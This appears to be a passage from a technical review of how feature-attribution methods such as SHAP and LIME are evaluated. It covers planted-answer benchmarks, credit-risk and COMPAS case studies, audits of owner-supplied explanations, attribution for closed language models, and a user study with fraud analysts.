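The reference answer may be more or less reliable. Sixteen queries give the true answer to whether the loan classifier ever responds to the postcode. If the bank publishes its own reasons for a refusal, those are only a reference explanation, because they may name features that would not have changed the decision, even if they come straight from the model's weights. Researchers can also generate data from their own rule and treat the features in it as correct, but a classifier trained on the data may have learned something else. Miró-Nicolau,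 Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, therefore distinguish the truth about how the data arose from the truth about what the model does. They test explanations against the model's behaviour, even if the model relies on an accidental pattern.

### Which way to move a feature

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether their impossibility theorem matters for networks trained in the ordinary way. They used five tabular datasets, on the origin of wines, credit approval, chess outcomes, proteins in *E. coli* bacteria and the age of abalone (a shellfish), and three standard image datasets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On each dataset they trained ten networks with different random seeds. They drew 20 test inputs and scored every non-categorical feature, or ten sampled pixels for images.

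They asked two questions about each feature: whether raising it increases the output more than lowering it, and whether the output is sensitive to it at all. To find the true answers, they made 20 copies of the input that differed only in that feature, with values spread evenly up to 10% of the feature's range on either side of the original. To find the direction, they compared the average output of the higher copies with that of the lower ones. They counted the output as sensitive to the feature if it varied more across these copies than it did for 80% of a comparison sample of 100 inputs. Spreads from 1% to 50% gave similar results.

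Bilodeau and colleagues counted a score as predicting "increase" if it was above a threshold, and "sensitive" if its absolute value was. They tried 40 thresholds and plotted the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms. Random guessing gives a diagonal line on such a plot.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients stayed near the diagonal in almost every test. On tabular data, three local methods sometimes did much better: the gradient, SmoothGrad (the average gradient at random points near the input) and LIME. But they also failed in many cases. On images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tabular data were often simple, which would make the slope at the input a better guide to nearby outputs. They publish the curves without a summary number, so "close to guessing" is a judgement by eye.

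Part of SHAP's failure on the direction question arises because the test treats the sign of the score as the direction of the feature's effect. Even in a linear model, a feature that always raises the output has a negative SHAP score whenever its value is below the average, so the sign gives the right direction for only about half of the inputs. This may also explain why Integrated Gradients did better when the reference was each feature's minimum instead of its average. No value lies below the minimum, so in a linear model the sign is always right. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that researchers do interpret the sign as the direction in published applications. Their experiment is good evidence against that practice, but it does not test what someone could learn by using the score and the average together.

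Finding the true direction took 20 queries per feature, whereas each SHAP estimate for tabular data averaged over 500 feature sets and 100 background records, which can require 50,000 classifier outputs.

### Small classifiers that one can query completely

Marques-Silva and Huang's count of all functions of four yes/no features, described earlier, treats every function as equally likely. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) also studied trained classifiers. They fitted decision trees to six public datasets with six to ten yes/no features and computed exact SHAP scores and the logically relevant features for all 3,200 possible inputs. They treated all inputs to a tree as equally likely.

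| Dataset | Features | Inputs | Irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one | Irrelevant feature near the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corral | 6 | 64 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| mux6 | 6 | 64 | 59.4% | 0% |
| 3of9 | 9 | 512 | 56.6% | 30.9% |
| xd6 | 9 | 512 | 56.3% | 45.7% |
| mof3710 | 10 | 1,024 | 3.1% | 0% |
| par5+5 | 10 | 1,024 | 32.3% | 0% |

"Near the top" means among the top two of six features, or the top three of nine or ten. In total, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 995 of the 3,200 inputs, or 31%. That is about three times the rate among all four-feature functions, but the range from 3% to 59% is more informative than the average. The datasets are artificial logic problems, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen with a bank's data. No relevant feature in these six trees had a SHAP score of exactly zero, so one of the failures from the proofs did not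 occur.

Huang and Marques-Silva also ran the public SHAP software on the same trees. It ranked the features in the same order as the exact scores for only 113 inputs, or 3.5%. This is a strict standard, since ten features form 45 pairs and a single swap between nearly equal scores prevents a match. Still, the errors are too large to dismiss, with more than four pairs in the wrong order for 71% of inputs and more than eight for 30%. The choice between marginal and conditional SHAP cannot explain these errors, because the two agree when features are independent, as they were here.

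The comparison with the software is now mainly of historical interest, because newer estimators such as OddSHAP are far more accurate for the same number of evaluations. Exact scores are also available for much larger models. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) computes them for models whose payoffs are products of one factor per feature, or weighted sums of such products, a class that includes decision trees. It computed all the exact scores for a survival model with 396,065 features in about five minutes. The method needs the model's formula, so it does not help someone who can only query the model, but it can supply reference values for testing estimators. The results on logical relevance are not out of date in the same way, because they already use exact scores. A better estimator would only reproduce those rankings more faithfully.

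### A credit-risk model with its own explanation

Bertossi and colleagues compared RESP and SHAP, which used only a classifier's outputs, with an explanation taken from inside the classifier. Chaofan Chen and others had designed the classifier to be readable, but the published description was incomplete, so Bertossi and colleagues had to rebuild it. It predicts whether an applicant will make a payment more than 90 days late, using data from a public challenge set by FICO, a US credit-scoring company. The classifier sorts 23 features into ten groups, such as delinquency and recent inquiries, computes a risk for each group, and combines the ten risks into one. Its own explanation consists of up to two features from each of the two groups that add most to the combined risk.

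They explained the 1,020 test applicants whom the model classed as bad risks. RESP could change at most one other feature before changing the one being scored, and for 101 applicants it found no explanation within that limit. The time since the most recent credit inquiry was most often the top feature in both the model's own explanations and RESP's, but it never came first under SHAP. These are totals over all applicants, so they do not show that RESP and the model's own explanation chose the same top feature for the same applicant.

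Bertossi and colleagues compared the top four features for each applicant. RESP shared at least one feature with the model's explanation for 86.8% of applicants, and SHAP did for 88.5%. They also report the average Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two sets combined. It was 0.276 between the model's explanation and RESP, 0.213 between the model's explanation and SHAP, and 0.263 between RESP and SHAP.

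Two random sets of four out of 23 features share at least one feature 56% of the time and have an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.11. All three explanations agree more than this, but two sets of four that share only two features have a Jaccard similarity of 0.33. RESP's advantage over SHAP is small, and SHAP does better when we count applicants with any shared feature, partly because RESP gave no explanation for 101 applicants.

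One applicant's case shows why the reference, the model's own explanation, is open to dispute. The applicant's external risk estimate was 61, and that feature had the largest RESP score of all 23. The model's explanation listed it third, behind two delinquency features, because its group added 1.29 to the total and the delinquency group added 1.74. Yet raising the estimate to 81 would have reversed the decision, since by the weights in the paper the predicted risk would have fallen from 0.61 to about 0.37. Changing either of those delinquency features alone would not have been enough. The model's explanation describes how the applicant's present values add up, whereas RESP measures what other values would do. Bertossi and colleagues conclude that RESP may be the better explanation here, which is reasonable for an applicant who wants a different decision. But if so, agreement with the model's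 explanation cannot also be the measure of how good a score is.

Bertossi and colleagues attribute SHAP's neglect of the recent-inquiries feature to the population it used, which consisted of past records. In those records, good and bad outcomes were about equally common for each value of the feature, so knowing that value alone hardly changed the average. When several other features were already fixed, few records matched, and fixing this one too made no further difference. They expect that a better model of the population would remove the effect.

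The choice of population also complicates Bertossi and colleagues' comparison of Kernel SHAP with exact SHAP. For 58% of applicants, the two methods agreed on at most two of the top four features, and the average Jaccard similarity was 0.44. The researchers attribute the disagreement to approximation, but their exact scores were conditional and Kernel SHAP's were marginal, so the methods were partly estimating different quantities.

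A second dataset, of 284,807 card transactions, has no reference explanation. Bertossi and colleagues used it only to test how much the scores depend on how values are grouped. All 30 features are continuous, so they divided each into buckets with equal numbers of transactions. RESP's most common top features stayed much the same with 10 to 500 buckets. SHAP's top features became more evenly spread as the number of buckets grew, because fixing even one feature to a narrow bucket left few matching transactions.

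With 500 buckets, 84% of the flagged transactions had one or two features in common between the top fours of RESP and SHAP, and 10.5% had none. (The main text of the paper instead has 85% sharing at least two. That cannot be right, because the average Jaccard similarity would then be at least 0.28, and the paper reports 0.22.)

A grouping test should also measure how much the scores vary when the grouping stays the same. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), which compares LIME and SHAP on US census records, does this for LIME by rerunning it with different random seeds.

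### Benchmarks with planted answers

Someone who designs how a model depends on its features knows the correct answer in advance. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each network has one simple behaviour. They define the correct scores by replacing features with a reference value, usually 0. The table gives the mean squared error of three methods that need only queries to the model. Errors are comparable only within a row.

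| Behaviour of the network | Kernel SHAP | Shapley sampling | LIME (linear regression) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.470 | 0.055 | 0.179 |
| One feature changes another's weight | 0.128 | 0.073 | 0.099 |
| All features must be true | 0.355 | 0.010 | 0.064 |
| Any true feature is enough | 0.352 | 0.010 | 0.064 |

Too few samples, or some detail of the implementation, is a more likely cause of Kernel SHAP's large errors than its use of a linear formula, which is the explanation Lee and colleagues give. The linear formula cannot be the main reason, because with enough samples Kernel SHAP's regression returns exact Shapley values even for a nonlinear model, and Shapley sampling estimates the same values with a fraction of the error. Someone who saw only the first column might wrongly blame the Shapley value itself.

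Lee and colleagues also trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word, then measured how much of the total score each method assigned to that word. Deleting one word at a time and recording the change in output gave the trigger all of the score, compared with 67% for Shapley sampling, 37% for LIME and 14% for Kernel SHAP. In a version of the model that responded less reliably to the trigger, no method assigned it more than 8%, and it is unclear how much of that was due to the methods. Deletion is well suited to this test because a single word determines the response. If a prompt contained the trigger twice and one copy was enough, both copies would score 0, like the rejected loan applicant's flags under COUNTER.

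Other benchmarks generate data from a known rule and train a network on it. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, generated records with 20 features, of which only five or six mattered. When the rule was linear, LIME found 92% of the top five features and gave 17% of the credit to noise features. When the rule contained products of features, LIME found 37% of the top six and gave 63% of the credit to noise. Random scores would find 30% and give 70% to noise, so LIME recovered very little. A version of SHAP that uses the network's internals found 48% and gave 50% to noise. Katakam's own method, which also needs the internals, found 52% and gave 40% to noise.

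These percentages measure agreement with the rule. The networks matched every training label, including those that random noise had made wrong, so they may have learned to respond to the noise features too. A score that gives some credit to those features could then describe the network accurately. The reference also multiplies the rule's slope by the feature's value, which is close to how Katakam's method works and may favour it.

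Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the reference answer from the trained model. In one test, they remove one part, such as the wings, from silhouettes of artificial birds and record how much the output changes. The training data include birds with missing parts, so removing a part does not create the kind of unfamiliar input that complicated the intrusion study.

The results depended heavily on the measure. On overlap with the true importance, where a perfect score is 1, LIME came last with 0.29, and the three gradient-based methods scored 0.38. Another measure was whether important areas received higher scores than randomly chosen ones, where guessing would get 0.5. LIME came first on this measure with 0.93, and the gradient-based methods scored between 0.50 and 0.56. LIME gave scores to whole patches of the image, which helped it separate the bird from the background,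 but it did not divide the credit correctly among the bird's parts.

In the tabular test, the true importance of a feature was the change in output when its value fell by 0.01. The gradient's overlap with this reference was 0.98, compared with 0.78 for LORE (which learns local decision rules from queries), 0.60 for Kernel SHAP and 0.56 for LIME. The gradient's high score is expected, because it measures almost the same thing as the reference. Kernel SHAP instead replaced missing features with 0, which can be a much larger change. A shortage of samples is unlikely to be the main reason for its lower score, because it had 25 samples and three features form only eight sets. On time series, by contrast, Kernel SHAP treated up to 1,251 time steps as separate features, and its overlap fell to 0.007. RISE, a query-only method that masks whole stretches at random, reached 0.52.

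Tests with planted shortcuts have produced more favourable results. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) adds a marker to a classifier's input images or a line to its input text, then looks for unusual reliance on one of the two. Its method flagged every case with an image shortcut and 73.8% of those with a text shortcut, with no false alarms. *Hide and Seek* (2026) makes a shortcut increasingly available during training, so that the classifier relies less on the real content of the images. The average size of the scores for real content correlated with the classifier's accuracy without the shortcut, at 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. However, both papers test their own methods, and detecting a strong dependence is easier than predicting what a small change to one feature will do.

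### What each test counts as correct

The same scores can pass one of these tests and fail another. The rejected loan applicant's original SHAP scores (5/24, 2/24, 2/24 and 0) pass Huang and Marques-Silva's test, because every relevant feature ranks above the irrelevant one. They fail a test of sensitivity to single changes, like that of Bilodeau and colleagues, because three features have positive scores even though no single change alters this rejection. If the reference input sets every flag to 0, as in *XAI-Units*, the correct values are 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0, so the scores have the right order but the wrong sizes.

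| Test | Source of the answer | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Bilodeau and colleagues | queries to trained networks | the effect of small changes to one feature |
| Huang and Marques-Silva | queries on every input | relevant features rank above irrelevant ones |
| Bertossi and colleagues | the model's weights | the features that add most to the predicted risk |
| Lee and colleagues | a network built by hand | the effect of replacing features with a reference value |
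| Katakam | the rule behind the data | the rule's slope times the feature's value |
| Miró-Nicolau and colleagues | queries to trained models | the effect of removing a part or lowering a value by one step |

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, test explanations without having to say how much credit each feature deserves. They turn an explanation into a curve for each feature, add the curves up, and check how well the total reproduces the model's outputs on new inputs. Across 13 real datasets and nine synthetic designs, the results depended on whether the features were correlated. SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence, which plots the average output as one feature varies, when features were independent, but it came first on real data with correlated features. Its success there is compatible with its poor results on direction,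 because curves that reproduce most outputs well can still slope the wrong way near a particular applicant.

Correlated features also make it harder to define a correct answer. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) tests groups of five correlated features and treats equal credit within each group as the correct answer. The paper acknowledges that a model may use only one feature of a correlated pair, in which case unequal credit is legitimate. In the earlier example where the postcode always matches the default flag, conditional SHAP would be right and marginal SHAP wrong by the equal-credit standard. An auditor who wants to know which of the two features the bank's program uses would conclude the opposite.

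Anyone reporting a benchmark result for "SHAP" needs to state which version they tested. Sarpong and Commey note that the marginal and conditional SHAP scores of perfectly correlated features can differ by an arbitrary factor. They also cite work on Integrated Gradients in which changing the reference from zero to the average reversed the sign of most features' scores for the same model and input.

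## Classifiers in use: credit, recidivism and language models

Researchers who test feature-relevance scores can usually query a classifier as often as they like, but when a classifier is in use, its owner decides who may query it, what each query costs, and sometimes which of its inputs others may see.

### COMPAS: a fixed sample and hidden inputs

*Reprogramming Fairness* (Humerick, 2020) reports that judges in many US states use risk assessments when deciding the length of a sentence. One well-known tool, Northpointe's COMPAS, predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its secret formula computes a raw score from up to 137 questionnaire items and converts it to a number from 1 (lowest risk) to 10.

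In 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, alleged that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica had the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, together with their age, sex, race and criminal history. It could not query the program, so it fitted a logistic regression that predicted the scores from these features, with age divided into three broad groups. Black defendants tended to get higher scores when the other features were the same.

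Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that this result rests on a wrong assumption about age. According to Northpointe's documentation, the raw score falls in a straight line with age, and only age and age at first arrest can lower it. The lowest score at each age should therefore belong to someone with no criminal history whose first arrest is the current one. In a plot of scores against age, such people often did lie along the lower edge, but the edge was curved. Each extra year lowered the general score by about 0.056 up to age 33, 0.033 from there to 50, and 0.021 after that. The yearly drop in the violent-crime score shrank from 0.205 below age 22 to 0.026 above 48.

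Broad age groups cannot represent this curve. The median ages of Black and white defendants in the data are 27 and 33, respectively, and the curve puts a 27-year-old about 0.34 points higher on the general score than a 33-year-old. If both ages fall in the same group, the regression cannot attribute that difference to age. It can attribute part of it to race instead, because the Black defendants were younger on average.

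Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race, using four kinds of model for each of the two scores. Adding race reduced the typical error by only 2% to 3%, for example from 0.573 to 0.562 for the linear model of the general score. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

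That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Race reduced the error in all eight comparisons, and a gap between two groups can matter a lot to the people in them while explaining little of the overall variation. If the sample had two groups of equal size, and race were unrelated to the other features, the fall in error from 0.573 to 0.562 would correspond to an average gap of about 0.22 points, which is the effect of four years of age for a young adult. Such a gap would not prove that COMPAS uses race, because answers that nobody outside the company has seen could also produce it.

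Rudin and colleagues had none of the 12 items on work and education and none of the 10 on substance abuse. One question on the form asks how hard it is for the defendant to find a job above minimum wage. Several accounts of COMPAS therefore fit the same records:

- It depends on age along a curve and not on race, as they suggest.
- It depends on age in a straight line, as documented, and a hidden input bends the edge. This could happen if no older defendant in the sample had the lowest possible score on the work questions.
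- It relies heavily on social and economic questions whose answers are correlated with race. They raise this possibility themselves, because criminal history explained surprisingly little of what was left after age.
- Some scores come from wrong inputs. One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges had a violent-crime score of 1.

They could check their assumption about the lowest scores only for the inputs they had, and they acknowledge that nobody can verify their hypotheses without the formula. They also cite a 2019 analysis by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, who found which of the models that approximate COMPAS well depend most and least on race. With a fixed sample and hidden inputs, the range between them is more informative than a single coefficient.

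ProPublica also made an argument that does not depend on how COMPAS works. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Rudin and colleagues reply that a rule based on age alone, which predicts rearrest for everyone up to 24, also has a false-positive rate about 10% higher for Black defendants. But they also report that the disparity appears larger under COMPAS than under the age rule.

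Northpointe rejected the allegation, relying on a different kind of fairness in which defendants with the same score have the same chance of rearrest, whatever their race. Issues in Science and Technology's *What is “Fair”?* explains that a tool cannot satisfy both kinds when the groups have different rearrest rates. ProPublica's finding about error rates is unaffected by the criticism of its regression, though people can disagree about whether the finding shows unfairness. ProPublica's claim that COMPAS scores Black defendants higher than white defendants of the same age and criminal history remains unproven.

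A few queries would have settled some of these questions. Resubmitting one questionnaire with different ages would have traced the age curve directly. Rudin and colleagues also describe the case of Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole and only afterwards noticed an error on his COMPAS form. He could not show that the error had affected his score. Submitting the form once with the wrong answer and once with the right one would have shown whether it had.

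### Explanations supplied by the owner

Northpointe, the classifier's owner, explained it in its documentation. Outsiders could test that explanation against the records because its claims covered every defendant, whereas an explanation of a single decision may apply to hardly anyone else.

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how many decisions an outsider needs to check explanations of this second kind. The auditor could be a regulator or a group of applicants who pool the letters they received. The auditor sees the classifier's label and the owner's explanation for each person in a random sample of the population, but cannot choose the inputs. Each explanation is a region around the person and a simple rule that should match the classifier within that region. For the rejected loan applicant, the region could be "everyone with a recent default"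 and the rule "reject".

An explanation fails if its rule gives the wrong label for more than a tolerated share of the people in its region. To estimate how many explanations fail, the auditor has to find other people in each explanation's region. In the loan example, half the population has a recent default, so 1,000 records include about 500 people to test the rule on. If an explanation instead fixed ten independent flags, each present in half the population, its region would cover one person in 1,024. The same 1,000 records would then include about one such person, possibly the applicant.

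Let λ be the share of the population in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of records an auditor needs grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. With fewer records, every auditing method has some classifier and set of explanations for which its estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. The proof requires a mild condition on the population, which normally holds when a feature varies continuously. They also give a method that succeeds with a number of records roughly proportional to 1/λ. An audit therefore needs about ten times as many records if the regions are ten times smaller.

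Regions can shrink very fast as features are added. In one of their examples, the population lies on three nested spheres in d dimensions, and the classifier gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, either a linear rule misclassifies at least a sixth of the people in the ball where it applies, or that ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 20 features, that is less than one person in a billion. They expect explanations of image classifiers to be similarly local, but they base this on published pictures and did not measure it.

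The theorem does not cover SHAP, because a SHAP score has no region or rule, but SHAP scores are not much easier to check. An applicant who knows the average output can confirm that the scores add up to the right total, but cannot tell from this whether the bank has shifted part of one feature's score to another. Passing the audit also does not prove honesty, because an explanation can match the classifier's labels and still mislead in other ways.

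Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend a third-party auditor with more access, perhaps to the model's full specification or its training data, and leave the kind of access to future work. Being able to query the model on made-up inputs would already help a lot, because the auditor would not have to wait for real applicants to fall into a region. As in the earlier test for influence, a few hundred random queries without a disagreement would show that the rule is rarely wrong in the region. But the auditor would have to draw those inputs as they occur in the population, which again requires outside data.

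### Closed language models

Companies that sell access to language models usually let customers query them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, applied LIME and Kernel SHAP to twelve models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was available only through an interface. In one task, the models classified sentences as positive or negative. LIME deletes random selections of words, so the researchers warned the model in the prompt that the sentence might be empty. For each altered sentence, they obtained the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the first word of the answer, so the method needs an interface that returns probabilities.

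Each explanation took 1,000 altered inputs, so explaining 50 examples takes 50,000 queries, which Liu and colleagues priced at more than $100 for GPT-4o. To save money, they computed explanations from a small model and used them for the large one. They first tested, on a sample of up to 50 examples, whether the small model's explanations were at least 90% as good as the large model's. After that, they used the small model's explanation for an input only if both models gave that input the same label. For GPT-4o and LIME, this cut the cost by an average factor of about nine on the sentiment task and three on multiple-choice questions.

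Their measure of quality is the share of altered inputs for which the explanation's linear formula predicts the model's label. On the sentiment task, explanations from Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, predicted GPT-4o's label 89% of the time. But a formula can score well on this measure without identifying the words that matter. Explanations of the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, predicted that model's own labels 98.8% of the time but GPT-4o's only 26% of the time, probably because the smallest model gave almost every altered sentence the same label. If so, a formula that gave every word a score of zero and always predicted that label would have matched the smallest model almost every time.

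Two further tests are more convincing because they measure what happens when someone acts on the scores. In both, Liu and colleagues scored whole examples in a prompt instead of single words. In the first, they removed the lowest-scoring examples while GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its original performance. Averaged over eight tasks, they could remove 60% of the examples using GPT-4o's own explanations, 55% using borrowed explanations, and 46% by random deletion. In the second, they added misleading examples until GPT-4o's accuracy on a sentiment task fell below 80%, then deleted every example with a negative score. Accuracy rose to 94.2% with GPT-4o's own explanations and 94.0% with borrowed ones, compared with 87.1% after random deletion.

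Borrowed explanations are less suitable for an audit. The check on each input only compares labels, so it cannot detect when two models agree for different reasons. If GPT-4o had an unusual weakness, such as an undue response to a particular name, a small model from another company might well not share it. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) relies even more on a substitute. It takes a fixed answer from the closed model and uses a smaller open model to compute how changes to the prompt affect the probability of that answer. This reduces calls to the closed model, but the scores describe how the smaller model responds.

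Some interfaces return only text, and the same prompt can produce different answers. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a method for this situation. The method replaces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time with tokens of similar meaning and collects several answers to each version of the prompt. It converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A token gets a high score if answers to the original and altered prompts differ more from each other than answers to the same prompt do. A 20-token prompt with five replacements per token and 20 answers per version requires 2,020 queries.

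Rauba and colleagues consider the task too new for benchmark comparisons, so they support the method with examples and tests of its settings. In one example, a model's legal advice was sensitive to the name of the person involved, which should have been irrelevant. An auditor can follow up such a result by changing the name and collecting more answers. A low score is harder to interpret. If all the replacements for a word mean nearly the same thing, the word can score close to zero even though deleting it would change the answer. Like COUNTER, the method can miss two words when either would be enough on its own to produce the answer.

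### People who review credit and fraud cases

Even a correctly computed score may not help the person making the decision. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, who completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets: German loan applications, US home-equity credit lines, incomes, maternal health and card payments. For every dataset, most participants reported no particular knowledge of the subject.

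For each case, participants saw the model's risk score, the applicant's or customer's data and, except in a control condition, an explanation. The explanation was a bar chart of the four features with the largest scores, with a short sentence about each. Participants then decided "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence, and said whether the explanation was clear. The layout never changed, but the scores came from eight versions of the Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in missing features.

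The table shows odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a value above 1 means higher odds than without an explanation. For clarity, the comparison is with the average explanation.

| Source of the missing values | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform draws from a range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal, drawn together from one record | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
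| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Altered inputs that change the output | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Records with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. For the best version, the standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.7, which is consistent with anything from a slight harm to a moderate benefit. Conditional SHAP, altered inputs and averages raised confidence most. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write that explanations consistently increased confidence, but the increases for uniform draws and the first marginal version are small enough to be due to chance.

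They see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is a bad sign, but it does not prove that people followed the model when they should have overruled it. Participants were much less accurate when the model's score was far from the truth, perhaps because they followed the score or perhaps because those cases were harder.

The usual measures of quality did not predict which explanations people found useful. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measured, among other things, how few features received most of the relevance, how stable the scores were under small changes to the input, and how quickly the model became uncertain when they removed the top features. The version based on records with outputs in a chosen range did best on the first measure, the version based on uniform draws on the second, and the version based on zeros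 on the third. These were the three versions that participants rated less clear than average. Across individual cases, no measure was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and concentrating relevance on fewer features was associated with less confidence.

The explanations participants saw also contained approximation error, because the researchers trained neural networks to predict the scores within milliseconds. When zeros replaced the missing values, the predicted top feature matched the one from a much longer calculation 90% of the time. It matched least often for the two versions that raised confidence most, conditional SHAP (63%) and altered inputs (53%).
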